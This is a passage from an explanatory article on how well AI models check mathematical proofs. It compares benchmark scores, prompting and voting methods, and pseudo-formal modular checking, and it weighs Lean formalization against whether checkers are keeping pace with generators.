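3. They subtracted the average state before a miss from the average state before a correct objection, which gave a direction toward strictness. In the same way, they computed a direction toward leniency from flawless solutions.
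4. On new solutions, they added one of the two directions to the hidden state at paragraph breaks. A small classifier chose the direction by estimating whether the solution was correct.

After this change, Qwen3-8B recalculated the expression and correctly got x + 59. On Hard2Verify, the method raised the localization F1 of FARE-20B, a model trained specifically as a checker, from 41.5 to 51.1. FARE-20B located 37.3% of first errors, up from 28.5%, and also accepted more error-free proofs. It could therefore find some errors that it would ordinarily have let through, but it still failed to locate more than 60% of first errors.

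### Asking about every step

Changing the prompt from one that asks for the number of the first faulty step to one that asks for a verdict on every step raised the F1 of the strongest critics, while results for the others were mixed. Splitting the scores into clean and error accuracy, partly by calculation from the published averages, shows where the changes came from:

| Checker | Flawless passed: one number | Flawless passed: every step | Errors located: one number | Errors located: every step |
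|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 81.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% | 90.5% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.0% | 97.6% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 97.6% | 30.4% | 20.3% |

Pandit and colleagues suspect that judging every step makes a model inspect each one more closely and identify errors better. That fits the result for GPT-5, which located eight more errors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro located slightly fewer errors, and its whole gain came from fewer false alarms. All five critics passed more flawless proofs with the second prompt. This may be because the first prompt tells the critic to identify the first incorrect step and only later mentions that there may be none.

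GPT-4 did the opposite on BIG-Bench Mistake, but there it judged each step in a separate call, while the critics in Hard2Verify read the whole proof and return all their verdicts together.

### Longer thinking and repeated readings

More computing time helps when it goes into one long reading by the critic. On the task of judging every step, raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased gpt-oss-120B's F1 from 61.46 to 74.64 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.69 to 70.93. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms.

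Combining many short readings did not have the same effect. Pandit and colleagues drew 32 sets of verdicts for each proof from gpt-oss-20B at the low setting and simulated majority votes among 4 to 16 of them, but the votes were hardly better than a single reading. They argue that checking is sequential, so more time to think about each step helps more than several rushed judgments.

Another, simpler explanation is that a majority vote can only recover errors that a checker catches more than half the time. If a checker notices an error in 30% of its readings, independently, a majority of nine readings will notice it about 10% of the time, but at least one of the nine will notice it 96% of the time. Voting therefore removes both rare false alarms and errors that the checker rarely catches. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern on Hard2Verify, where a majority vote of eight raised the share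 of flawless proofs that Qwen3-8B passed from 78.6% to 92.1%, but the share of errors it located only from 18.0% to 18.8%.

Pooling the objections works much better. Wang, Singh and colleagues combined three readings by gpt-oss-120b in different ways and scored the verdicts on single steps:

| Method | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading (average of three) | 53.7% | 93.3% | 68.2 |
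| Majority vote | 52.4% | 94.4% | 67.4 |
| Every objection counts | 74.1% | 87.3% | 80.2 |
| The three discuss their objections | 78.6% | 86.4% | 82.3 |

Discussion added only about two points to simple pooling. It cost $12.35 for all 200 proofs, while a single reading by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored lower, at 73.7. The gain might be smaller on the localization task, where one false alarm fails a flawless proof.

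### Checking one's own proofs

Three of the checkers also wrote the proofs, so Pandit and colleagues could test whether a model judges its own work differently. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it themselves. The difference was small for GPT-5, but Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

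Gemini was also worst at finding errors in its own proofs, and GPT-5 did worst on Gemini's proofs too. Gemini may have the blind spot that Tsui measured, or its errors may simply be hard to see, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. GPT-5 had no special difficulty with its own errors. All three checkers found Claude Sonnet 4's errors easiest to catch. Claude, the weakest checker, flagged few errors in the stronger models' proofs.

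### Scores in 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues tested newer models on judging every step. Their prompt asks for a list of specific defects rather than a verdict on each step:

| Checker | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 85.0% | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 89.9% | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 89.0% | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5% | 90.3% | 69.5 |
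| GLM-5.2 | 55.5% | 92.5% | 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.6% | 93.6% | 66.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.4% | 96.0% | 53.8 |

Most of these models still accept about nine in ten correct steps and miss 40% or more of the faulty ones. GPT-5.4 does better because it catches more errors.

Scores have improved little since 2025. With Pandit and colleagues' original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 and GPT-5 scored 85.83. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.09, but the change of prompt probably explains part of that drop. gpt-oss-120b scored 74.64 with the original prompt and averaged 68.2 with the new one, which tells checkers to leave out vague complaints. Errors in the labels may also lower the best checkers' scores. On the other hand, some 2026 models may have seen the official solutions in training, which could raise their scores.

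Published scores from 2026 for naming the first faulty step appear to cover only smaller open models. The modified FARE-20B scored highest at 51.1, far below GPT-5's 69.72. Barkallah and colleagues also used Hard2Verify to test a method that checks a proof in separate parts.

### Fatal and recoverable errors

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers university mathematics. It collects 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a contest for college students. The researchers selected proofs on which their own model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, gave inconsistent verdicts, so the set is harder to judge than a random sample.

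Experts read each proof to the end instead of labeling only the first error, because a proof may contain a harmless slip before the mistake that ruins it. They separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. The labels give the first fatal error, the steps with recoverable errors, and suggested corrections. *FaithSieve* similarly defines the first erroneous step as the earliest one that makes the proof unreliable. The Hard2Verify guidelines, by contrast, required annotators to record every error, however minor.

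Checkers return a verdict with reasons, and gpt-oss-120b compares both with the experts' analysis. Its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. The F1 in this table gives credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if the reasons also match:

| Checker | Valid proofs passed | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
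| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.3% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 47.9 |

GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof but accepted more than 60% of the flawed ones.

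Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. They had it read each proof eight times and accept it only if all eight readings did. On 94 proofs held out of training, it reached an F1 of 82.1 for the plain verdict, against 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Requiring all eight readings to agree raised the share of flawed proofs it rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. This is further evidence for counting every objection instead of taking a majority vote.

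Expert labels are expensive. *LeanPRM* instead derives labels for 10,634 proofs and 152,005 steps from Lean translations, but some of these labels appear to be wrong. In an audit of 100 proofs before filtering, a judge disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. The team then removed the proofs whose first failure came from the translation. This filter can't catch every bad label, because the judge found the step sound in 13 of 30 cases labeled as mathematical errors.

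### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

Pandit and colleagues also compared solving with checking by having each of the three generators judge every step of its own proofs. For each problem, they calculated a solve rate, the share of steps that the annotators labeled correct, and a verification rate, the share of steps on which the model agreed with the annotators. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which makes the researchers somewhat optimistic that a checker need not be as capable as the generator it checks.

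The comparison favors checking because accepting a correct step counts as a success. Suppose a share *s* of the steps in a proof is correct, and a checker accepts a share *a* of the correct steps and flags a share *d* of the faulty ones. Its verification rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d*. A checker that accepts every step has *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, so its verification rate equals the solve rate, *s*. To exceed that rate, a checker only has to flag more faulty steps than correct ones.

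Even a very weak checker can be right about more steps than much stronger generators wrote correctly. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 1,063 of the 1,080 correct steps and flagged 79 of the 780 faulty ones, so it was right about 61.4% of the steps. The three generators had written 58.1% of them correctly. But when Pandit and colleagues asked Llama for the first faulty step, it found that step in 2 of 158 flawed proofs.

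The two rates also respond differently to guessing and to early mistakes. A coin flip gives the right verdict on half of all steps, but random text almost never contains a correct step of an olympiad proof. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at the third step and every later step depends on it, the solve rate is 20%. A checker that catches the mistake can mark the remaining seven steps wrong without examining them, because they inherit the error under the rules.

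Accuracy on whole proofs does not give a fair comparison either, because only 21% of the proofs are flawless and a checker that rejected all of them would be right 79% of the time. A more informative test would use equal numbers of sound and unsound proofs of problems that a model fails to solve, and measure how often the model can tell them apart.

Kong and colleagues asked whether models that write better proofs are also better checkers. They had models prove 31 qualifying-exam problems and check 91 proofs of the same problems. They then compared the models' rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Across 11 model settings, skill at writing proofs had a correlation of 0.78 with rejecting flawed proofs and −0.49 with passing valid ones. These effects largely cancel, leaving a correlation of 0.21 with overall F1. GPT-5.5 at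 its highest effort wrote acceptable proofs 62.1% of the time but had an F1 of 58.0 as a checker. GLM-5.2 had the best F1, 68.1, but wrote acceptable proofs only 36.0% of the time.

The correlations are rough because they come from only eleven settings and 31 problems. Kong and colleagues' own trained checker also graded the written proofs, so its mistakes affect the writing scores. Still, the kinds of errors differ between writing and checking, and this would be hard to attribute to chance. Across the whole benchmark, reasoning mistakes and incomplete arguments accounted for 28 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures at writing proofs, but 99 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a checker.

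## Checking a long proof in separate parts

Even the strongest critics miss some errors in olympiad proofs, and a research proof can be many times longer. Barkallah and colleagues try to make such proofs easier to check with pseudo-formalization, in which a model rewrites a proof as short modules and a checker then reads each module on its own. The idea comes from fully formal proofs, which a program can check because every statement has exactly one meaning and every lemma lists its assumptions. A pseudo-formal proof also lists its assumptions, but it is written in ordinary mathematical prose, so it can cite known theorems and use standard shortcuts.

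### How the method works

A module has three parts: premises, a conclusion and a proof of the conclusion. The rewritten proof also records which modules rely on which others, and this reliance can't be circular. A module can sit inside a larger one and inherit its assumptions. For example, if a section of a paper begins by letting S be a vector space, every lemma in that section may use S without introducing it again.

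The procedure has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a main theorem, the propositions that support it and the lemmas that support those. Its instructions forbid it to repair the argument or fill gaps. Further calls compare the modules with the original, and the model tries again if they differ.
2. A checker reads one module at a time. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of any results that the proof uses, but not the proofs of those results. It assumes that those results are true and judges whether the module's conclusion follows.
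3. A calibrator, which is another call to the same model, reads the original proof, the rewritten one and all the objections. It discards objections that the rewriting caused and matches the rest to places in the original. Its instructions also set how strict to be, because an author about to publish may want to hear about slips that other readers would ignore.
4. The whole procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

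Barkallah and colleagues illustrate the method with a solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy a certain condition and asks how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take. Lemma 4.2 of the solution shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its opposite −d. The proof of Lemma 5.1 wrongly infers from this that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2}, for example, contains no pair of opposites but has members of both signs. The rewritten proof places the exact conclusion of Lemma 4.2 next to the argument that misuses it, and the checker rejected Lemma 5.1.

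### Why each check stays short

The paper's main theorem bounds how much text a checker must read at once. Suppose that no module is longer than L characters and that modules are nested at most D levels deep. To check one module, the checker needs the module itself, the premises of the modules around it (at most D), and the statements of the results it uses. A module can use at most L results, because naming each one takes at least one character. The checker therefore reads at most L(D + L + 1) characters. This bound does not depend on the number of modules, n, so a longer proof needs more checks but not longer ones.

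For example, a module of 1,500 characters might sit inside two others and use four earlier results. If the text from each of those six takes up 500 characters, the checker reads 6 × 500 + 1,500 = 4,500 characters, whether the proof has 20 modules or 200. The theorem's bound is far looser. With L at 1,500 and D at 3, it is over two million characters, which is longer than most papers. The theorem is therefore about how the amount of reading grows with the length of the proof. The practical evidence comes from Hard2Verify, where the average length of a module check did not increase with proof length.

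Short checks should help if models get worse as their input grows. But the theorem does not show that the verdicts are right, and it covers only the second stage. The calibrator and the model that rewrites the proof both still read the whole proof. A proof with more modules also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm, as in the simple model of length, so splitting helps only if each short check is accurate enough to make up for that.

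### One objection is enough

Barkallah and colleagues call the rule for combining runs pessimistic, because one objection is enough to reject a proof however many runs approve it. As with the pooled readings by gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify, more runs tend to raise recall and lower precision. If each run wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time and the runs are independent, at least one of eight runs will reject it 34% of the time. Users can therefore choose the number of runs based on whether a missed error or a false alarm is worse.

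Repeated readings also make many of the same mistakes, as they did on DeltaBench. On FirstProofGradingBench, the harder of the paper's two research benchmarks, one ordinary reading of each proof found 54% of the errors. If each reading had an independent 54% chance of finding each error, two readings would have found 79%, but recall hardly changed as the researchers added more readings.

With modules, recall on the same benchmark rose from 66% to 71%. To save money, all of these runs used the same rewritten version of each proof, whereas on the other benchmarks each run wrote its own. Any error hidden by the rewriting would have stayed hidden in every run, which may partly explain why recall rose so little.

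### Errors from research papers

For ArxivMathGradingBench, Barkallah and colleagues collected mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors later posted a correction with a note about a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. They narrowed the candidates with a keyword search and a small model, then checked them by hand until they had 100 papers containing 109 errors. The checker receives the uncorrected version of each paper and returns a list of errors with their locations.

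In one note, the author explains that the proof of Lemma 5 overlooked an equation, that this affects the main result and that nobody knows whether that result is true. Another reports a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1 that leaves the main results unchanged. A third mentions only "Minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1", which doesn't show what was wrong or whether a checker should have flagged it.

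A model scores each reported error only by its location, and the error counts if it lies anywhere in a result that the author named, including any step of its proof. If the mistake is in one claim in a long proof of Theorem 1, an objection to a different claim in that proof also counts. Barkallah and colleagues tried a stricter rule on 35 of the papers, requiring the checker to name the same result as the author. The modules' lead over ordinary reading grew under this rule.

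FirstProofGradingBench also has labels for what is wrong. It uses AI-written proofs from the second batch of First Proof problems, which came up in mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. From the 39 proofs, the researchers removed all those by one system, which had made many errors, then kept only those whose referees agreed either that major revisions were necessary or that the proof was essentially flawless. That left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. Each of the 24 errors is labeled with the exact passage that contains it and a description of the problem. For example, one proof about von Neumann algebras wrongly defines an object that the argument relies on.

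Keeping only the proofs that referees agreed on makes the labels more reliable but may remove the hardest cases, as may have happened in ProcessBench. The set is also so small that one error changes recall by more than four percentage points.

### Results

The baseline in these experiments is a critic that reads the whole proof and lists the errors. It uses the same model as the modules:

| Benchmark | Model and runs | Errors found, whole proof | Errors found, modules | False alarms with modules |
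|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5.4 mini, 8 runs | about 90% | about 90% | 28% fewer per proof |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | GPT-5.4 mini, 8 runs | roughly 60% | roughly 60% | over 20% fewer per paper |
| FirstProofGradingBench | GPT-5.5, 1 run | 54% | 66% | 77% precision, against 76% |

On Hard2Verify, the two methods found about the same number of faulty steps, but the modules raised fewer false alarms. The modules also caught every faulty step in a larger share of the flawed proofs. On the research papers, the modules had higher recall than the baseline for any given number of runs. Even with eight runs, though, both methods missed roughly 40% of the labeled errors, and both reported several errors per paper that matched no label. On a subset of 35 papers, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and the full GPT-5.4 all did considerably better with modules, so the benefit does not seem to disappear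 as models improve.

For FirstProofGradingBench, the researchers used a stronger model and gave both methods longer instructions. The checker had to look up definitions on the web, test every condition of each cited theorem and search for counterexamples. A separate check tested whether the proof addressed the assigned problem or only an easier version of it. The modules found about 16 of the 24 errors in one run, and the baseline found about 13. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the modules also did better on the other two benchmarks.

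The scores also depend on GPT-5.5, which judges whether a reported error matches one that the referees found. The same model also merged the referees' reports into labels and did the checking. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the matches it accepted for the modules and disagreed with two. If a quarter of all accepted matches were wrong, precision would fall from 77% to about 58%. Eight cases are too few to establish the rate, and the judge may wrongly accept the baseline's matches just as often.

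One run with modules costs as much as nine or ten ordinary readings. Eight runs on all 200 Hard2Verify proofs cost $264 with modules and $30 without, and on the 100 research papers they cost $772 and $76. The researchers say more ordinary readings would not close the gap, because each one raises recall but lowers precision.

### What each stage adds

A method with so many calls could do better merely because it makes more of them. To test this, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the procedure and reran it on Hard2Verify:

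| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip the comparison of the modules with the original | Slightly worse, and about a quarter cheaper |
| Skip the module checks; one call reads the original and the rewritten proof and looks for errors | Better than the baseline, worse than the full method |
| Treat every objection to a module as a real error | Worse than the baseline |
| Skip the rewriting; one call per original step, with the whole solution in view | Fewer false alarms but far fewer errors found |
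| Skip the rewriting; one call per original step, with only that step and the problem in view | Worse than the previous version on both precision and recall |

Extra calls alone do not explain the benefit. Checking each original step with the whole solution in view took about as many calls per run as checking modules, since a solution has 9.3 steps and 9.9 modules on average. But checking the original steps took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the baseline found with a single call. The rewriting helps even without separate checks, perhaps because a proof is easier to read when its assumptions are spelled out.

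The calibrator is the most important part of the method. Without its judgment, the method does worse than a single critic reading the original proof, so many objections to modules must be mistaken or concern flaws that the rewriting introduced. The calibrator reads the full original proof, and on Hard2Verify it is also instructed to look for errors that the module checks missed. Some of the method's success therefore comes from rereading the whole proof, guided by the module checks.

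### Three objections

A rewritten proof may differ from the original. If the model adds a flaw, the calibrator can compare the two versions and drop the objection. It is harder to detect when the model supplies a missing argument, because the module then passes its check and no objection reaches the calibrator. To prevent this, the instructions tell the model to leave any step the author merely asserted as a bare assertion. On FirstProofGradingBench, an additional check compares the two whole proofs for definitions, conditions or citations that the rewriting dropped or changed. However, the same model does the rewriting and the comparing, so it could overlook its own repairs. Skipping the comparison causes only a small loss, which suggests either that the rewriting is usually faithful or that the comparison seldom catches the unfaithful cases. Barkallah and colleagues propose training models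 to write their proofs as modules from the start, which would remove the problem.

A second worry is that a proof could be wrong even if every module is sound. One lemma may use another without meeting its conditions, a symbol may change meaning between lemmas, or a list of cases may leave one out. Such an error should surface in the module that combines the parts, because its checker is given the statements of the results it uses and must confirm that their conditions hold. The mistake in the IMO solution was of this kind. The main theorem is also a module, so a missing case should surface there at the latest. This is a good answer in principle, but the paper does not separately measure how often the method catches such errors.

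A checker may report a real error that has no label, because researchers disclose only the mistakes they know about and choose to mention. Suppose a checker finds 65 of the 109 labeled errors in ArxivMathGradingBench and reports 400 other errors, four per paper. Its measured precision is 65/465, or 14%. If half of the 400 unmatched reports were real errors, its true precision would be 265/465, or 57%. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat the measured precision as a lower bound.

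The missing labels also complicate the comparison between the methods. Modules produced fewer unmatched reports than the baseline, but on the research papers this could be because they found fewer real errors that were not labeled. Hard2Verify has labels for every step, and modules raised fewer false alarms there too, so they more likely did the same on the papers. FirstProofGradingBench avoids most of the problem by treating the referees' lists as complete, and the two methods had almost the same precision there.

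### Full formal proof

Instead of relying on a better reader, one can write a proof that a program can check. In a language such as Lean, a person writes every step in code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. Nobody needs to estimate the kernel's precision or recall, and it checks each line of a million-line proof as strictly as each line of a ten-line one. Writing the code is the hard part, because a person's proof skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work, and Lean needs both the skipped steps and the earlier results in code.

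Two projects from 2026 show how far AI has reduced that effort. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presents the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional advice from people on what to do next. A formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, followed in October. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines.

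The agents on Fermat's Last Theorem divided the work much as pseudo-formalization does. They kept a shared graph of theorem statements, and Lean compiled each proof against only the statements of the theorems it used. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains why this was not yet a full check. After the last piece was in place, the team rebuilt all 29,511 theorems as a single project, set to fail if the final theorem relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted everything. These checks rule out errors in how the parts fit together, which a language model might miss.

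The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and these reviews could be wrong, like any model's judgment. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma that was false as written, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. A checker of pseudo-formal modules can make the same mistake and let a flawed proof through. In Lean, the mistake would probably waste effort instead, because the kernel would not accept a proof of a false lemma.

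### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant. This check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line and mentions only whole numbers. The team also used a tool to confirm that its statement exactly matched the one in a reference file, and derived the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The check is harder for a theorem about von Neumann algebras, whose statement may rest on dozens of definitions. If one of those definitions is wrong, the kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

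Intermediate results need the same care. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem includes only the special cases of famous theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others that the argument requires, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

Proof-checking software can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus short proof of the theorem look valid. The developers have since fixed it. Checking a proof with a second kernel protects against a bug in one kernel, but not against a bug they share.

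### Where formal checking does not reach

A formal proof can show that a theorem is true without showing that a written proof of it is right. While formalizing the classification, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and used a different route. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong. A benchmark for finding errors would need the location of the flaw in the published argument, which a formal proof by another route doesn't supply. Other published papers in a benchmark may also contain errors that nobody has labeled.

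A failed formalization is also hard to interpret, because the error may be in the translation, as it was for some of LeanPRM's labels. Pseudo-formalization has a milder form of this problem, but the calibrator can check the original prose.

In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues argued that formal libraries were too incomplete for much of modern research and that formalizing a result could take months or years. The Fermat project weakens that argument, because the agents built missing parts of the theory themselves. But it followed a well-known human proof and used about six billion output tokens. At the rates in the experiments on research papers, that many tokens would cover eight-run pseudo-formal checks of about 4,500 papers. Smaller results can be much cheaper to formalize. Anthropic researchers took three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem,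 which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

Formal proofs this large are also hard for people to learn from. The code for Fermat's Last Theorem came out without comments and, according to its documentation, "has not been refereed as mathematics". A mathematician who wants to understand the argument still needs a readable proof, which somebody has to check separately.

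A kernel usually cannot check arguments outside mathematics, such as a medical diagnosis or an interpretation of an experiment, because they have premises and conclusions but no agreed axioms. Barkallah and colleagues expect modules to help with such arguments, though they have tested them only on mathematical proofs.

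## Do the benchmarks show that checkers are falling behind?

The same checkers score far lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, and it is tempting to conclude that checkers are losing ground to the models they check. That conclusion depends on five claims:

1. Frontier models write longer and harder solutions, and fewer of these end in an answer that a program can compare with a key.
2. Checkers do worse on such solutions.
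3. Checkers improve more slowly than generators.
4. A checker's localization score predicts how useful the checker is.
5. The errors in the benchmarks resemble the errors that matter.

### Longer, harder and open-ended solutions

The solutions in the benchmarks have clearly grown longer, and the share of open-ended problems rose from 10.3% in ProcessBench to 78.5% in Hard2Verify.

Part of the increase arose because Pandit and colleagues deliberately favored open-ended problems. They also estimated ProcessBench's share by a rough rule, counting a problem as open-ended if it came from Omni-MATH but was missing from the part of Omni-MATH that a program can grade. The two percentages describe only these two collections, so they don't measure what people ask models to do.

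There is still good reason to expect the trend to continue. Much recent progress in mathematical reasoning came from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses outcome rewards that a program can compute. Pandit and colleagues argue that the next frontier is problems whose solutions are hard to verify, such as proofs.

Harder mathematics is not always harder to check, though. A program can accept or reject a Lean proof of any length, as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. The claim therefore holds for proofs in ordinary prose, which these benchmarks contain, but not for everything that frontier models write.

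### What the drop in scores measures

Checkers that do well on ProcessBench lose between 41 and 56 points on Hard2Verify:

| Checker | Kind | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | PRM | 77.8 | 26.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Critic | 76.5 | 26.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 | 41.0 |
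| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 61.2 | 16.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Critic | 58.0 | 2.5 | 55.5 |

The two tests differ in their problems, generators, labeling rules and PRM thresholds, which weakens the comparison. Other evidence gives a rough idea of how much some of these differences matter.

Thresholds can't be the main cause, because critics have no threshold and their scores fell at least as much as those of Qwen's PRMs. The wording of the prompt matters more. When Pandit and colleagues asked 23 critics to judge every step instead of naming the first faulty one, 12 scores rose and 11 fell, by as much as 12.5 points in either direction. Shifts that large could reorder the critics but would not explain a 45-point drop.

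Harder problems probably explain much of the drop. Within ProcessBench, the generators and labeling rules stay nearly the same from the easiest source to the hardest. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 82.9 on grade-school problems and 43.0 on Omni-MATH, a drop of 40 points, while o1-mini fell only 11 points, from 93.2 to 82.4. Strong checkers thus lose less as problems get harder. The expert labelers also disagreed more on the hard problems, so some of each drop may come from the labels.

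The strength of the generator also matters, since the weakest generator in Hard2Verify made the errors that were easiest to catch. The effect of the stricter labels is harder to estimate, because that would require one set of solutions labeled under both rules. Checkers do worse on frontier solutions, but the 41-point drop for Qwen's PRM does not show how much length, difficulty and rigor each contributed.

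### Checkers of the same generation

The drop also doesn't measure the pace of progress, because it comes from giving the same checkers two different tests. Qwen's 72B PRM dates from January 2025, seven months before OpenAI released GPT-5, which wrote some of the proofs in Hard2Verify. An older checker's failure on a newer model's work doesn't show that newer checkers would fail too.

The PRM did well against models of its own generation. On the localization task in Hard2Verify, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 16.4 as a critic, while the PRM of the same size scored 37.3. At 7 billion parameters, the critic scored 16.0 and the PRM 32.5. The PRMs seem to have been tested on only half of the proofs, so their scores are less certain, but they are about twice as high.

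Long reasoning then put critics ahead. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in the same month as the PRM, scored 45.4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 within days of each other in April 2025, and they scored 21.3 and 57.3. GPT-5 reached 69.7 four months later. The best critics improved quickly during 2025 while the best PRM stayed the same, so checkers appear to have stalled only if their progress is measured by PRMs alone.

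A critic is a general model used to check reasoning, so each new generator is also a new critic. That makes it hard for checkers as a group to fall far behind, but a new model need not improve equally at generating and checking. Kong and colleagues found that models' skill at writing proofs had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with their overall skill at checking them. GPT-5.4 also judged single steps in Hard2Verify no better than GPT-5 did, though errors in the labels may have left little room for improvement.

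A better test would compare each year's checkers with the same year's generators. The best localization scores were 87.9 for o1-mini on ProcessBench in December 2024 and 69.7 for GPT-5 on Hard2Verify in October 2025. These scores are hard to compare because o1-mini was checking open models weaker than itself, while GPT-5 was checking its own proofs and those of its close rivals. The lower score may mean only that it is harder to check an equal than a weaker model.

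### What one model's agreement with another proves

In one audit, GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 of 48 errors that GPT-6 Astra had marked, which gives some indication of how well checkers performed in late 2026. *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) had two smaller models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, attempt questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects. GPT-6 Astra marked 3,197 errors in the failed attempts, about 4.5 per failure.

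This was an easier task than the one in ProcessBench. The prompt told GPT-6 Astra that the solution was wrong, so it never had to recognize a solution without errors. It had to list every uncorrected error, and nobody checked whether it had found the first error. Because the audit ignored missed errors, a checker that marked only obvious ones would have passed easily.

The confirmation rate depends on the auditor as well as the checker. Suppose that a share *p* of the marks are genuine errors, and that the auditor confirms a share *a* of the genuine ones and a share *b* of the false ones. It will then confirm *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* of all the marks. With *a* at 95%, the observed rate of 87.5% leads to very different conclusions:

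| False marks that the auditor accepts (*b*) | Marks that are genuine errors (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% |

Agreement is good evidence only if the auditor would have rejected most false marks. An auditor may share mistakes with a model from the same company, and it may be inclined to accept an objection that it reads before judging the step. GPT-6.1 Sol did not accept everything, since it rejected 9 of the 42 repairs that GPT-6 Astra proposed for the confirmed errors. But the audit contains no marks that people knew to be false, so *b* remains unknown.

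Li and colleagues also tested the marked steps without relying on a second opinion. They restarted the generators from just before a marked step, with and without GPT-6 Astra's repair. Over 2,478 pairs of attempts, the generators reached the reference answer 5.9% of the time without the repair and 9.7% with it. Failed attempts often contained several errors, so fixing one was not enough to correct most of them.

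The gains were larger on GPQA-Diamond, where both generators answered about 90% of the questions correctly. For errors that a generator tended to repeat, the repair raised Qwen's success rate from 17% to 41% and DeepSeek's from 5% to 27%, although these figures come from only 41 and 22 cases. The experiment did not compare these repairs with repairs at randomly chosen steps, and any correct sentence from a stronger model might have helped a little. Even so, the results suggest that many of the marks were in useful places.

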